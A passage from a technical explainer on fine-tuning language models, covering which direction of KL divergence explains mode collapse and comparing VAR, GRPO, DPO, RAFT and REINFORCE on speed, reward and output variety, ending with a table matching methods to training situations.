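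### Which direction of the KL divergence

Textbooks often describe weighted likelihood as covering all good responses and the policy gradient as concentrating on one kind. This description is based on the two divergences. KL(π*‖π_θ) averages over the target's responses and becomes very large if the policy almost never writes one of them. KL(π_θ‖π*) averages over the policy's responses, so leaving out a good response increases it only a little, while writing a bad one increases it a lot.

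An artificially limited policy shows the difference. Suppose that it writes two tokens, each A or B, and cannot make the second depend on the first:

| Response | Target π* | Lowest KL(π*‖π_θ) | Lowest KL(π_θ‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| BB | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| AB | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| BA | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A model trained with weighted likelihood produces both good responses, but half of its outputs are bad. A model trained with the policy gradient settles on one good response, which could equally well be AA or BB, and rarely produces a bad one.

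A real language model can make the second token depend on the first, so it could match this target exactly, and both divergences would then be zero. The direction of the divergence matters only to the extent that the network or the training procedure fails to reach π*.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a small β can concentrate π* on one response. A policy that reaches such a π* will produce almost nothing else, even if it was trained to cover the whole target distribution.

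Shenfeld's always-correct policy minimises KL(π_θ‖π_ref), a divergence that supposedly favours narrow distributions, yet it keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions.

RAFT and Zhu's positive-only training, which use only correct responses, lost variety fastest. This is hard to reconcile with the textbook description of weighted likelihood as mode-covering, since both methods resemble weighted likelihood. However, both sample from the latest policy in every round, so they have no fixed π* to cover. A developer who wants variety should therefore look at β, meaningless small differences in reward, and how often training resamples before considering the direction of the divergence.

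### How much time stored responses save

Weighted likelihood's practical appeal is speed, since a training run on stored responses generates no text. Du and colleagues compared VAR with GRPO on two 3-billion-parameter models. Both methods trained on OffsetBias, a preference dataset of about 8,500 examples, and a reward model scored their responses to test prompts about being helpful and harmless:

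| | Average reward | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 68.23 | 2 h 54 min |
| Qwen2.5-3B, VAR | 67.25 | 42 min |
| Llama3.2-3B, GRPO after supervised training | 60.34 | 3 h 8 min |
| Llama3.2-3B, VAR | 61.51 | 37 min |

VAR was about four times as fast as GRPO on Qwen and five times as fast on Llama, with rewards within 1.2 points of GRPO's. On Llama, GRPO needed supervised training first to remain stable. For comparison, an epoch on the Llama model took 28 minutes with plain supervised training and 32 minutes with DPO.

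The times don't include computing VAR's rewards beforehand, about 68,000 for this dataset with batches of eight, or generating the stored responses. A developer can spread this work over many runs by reusing the data, but not when a single run needs new data. The times are also for whole epochs, so GRPO may have reached VAR's score on Qwen well before its epoch ended.

The quality comparison is weaker still. The same reward model supplied VAR's training rewards and scored the results, so the test would not detect whether a method had exploited that model's weaknesses. The GRPO run on Llama also looks poorly tuned. Elsewhere in the paper, the same Llama model reaches 69.00 with DPO and 68.52 with VAR when each follows supervised training, both far above GRPO's 60.34. The row for the untrained Llama model in the GRPO comparison repeats the figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so it can't be used to measure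 how much either method improved Llama. Du and colleagues did not run PPO or REINFORCE.

Their evidence against DPO is broader. When training began from the pretrained version, VAR beat DPO on average reward for all ten models. When supervised training came first, VAR's lead shrank on all four Llama models, and DPO was slightly ahead on one of them. This suggests that part of VAR's advantage from the pretrained start came from imitating good responses. For the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated VAR's answers above the dataset's chosen ones in 71% of comparisons and DPO's above them in 49%. VAR won one of two general chat benchmarks and DPO won the other.

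Reusing existing responses saves time. These experiments don't show that weighted likelihood matches the quality of a well-tuned policy gradient, and RLOO's lead over RAFT in the earlier comparison on summaries and chat suggests that it doesn't.

### Matching the method to the run

The recommendations below assume that the developer can measure results independently of the training reward. Where a recommendation lists two methods, the developer should start with the first.

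| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scored responses already exist, and the hardware cannot generate text during training | Softmax-weighted likelihood with several responses per prompt | No sampling, and no separate estimate of Z(x) |
| The stored data pairs good responses with plausible bad ones | DPO, or QRPO if the rewards are reliable numbers | Uses the bad responses as well |
| The policy almost never solves the task, but a stronger model does | Supervised training on the stronger model's solutions, then REINFORCE | Fresh samples would contain almost no successes |
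| An automatic check exists, and the policy solves some of the problems | REINFORCE with a group baseline | Adapts to each prompt's success rate and ignores all-wrong groups |
| The team wants the simplest working program for a short run | RAFT, with clipping if it reuses samples | Close to GRPO in mathematics, until entropy falls |
| β is below about half the rewards' standard deviation | REINFORCE, or several rounds of weighted likelihood at a larger β | A single weighted round would rest on a few responses |
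| Existing skills must survive | REINFORCE, or RAFT on the policy's own responses | Stays closer to the starting model than training on other models' text |
| Users will sample many answers and keep the best | REINFORCE with a group baseline, and an entropy bonus if variety falls | Training on correct responses alone loses variety fastest |
| Agents take dozens of steps, and each attempt is expensive | PPO with a pretrained critic | Gets more from each response |
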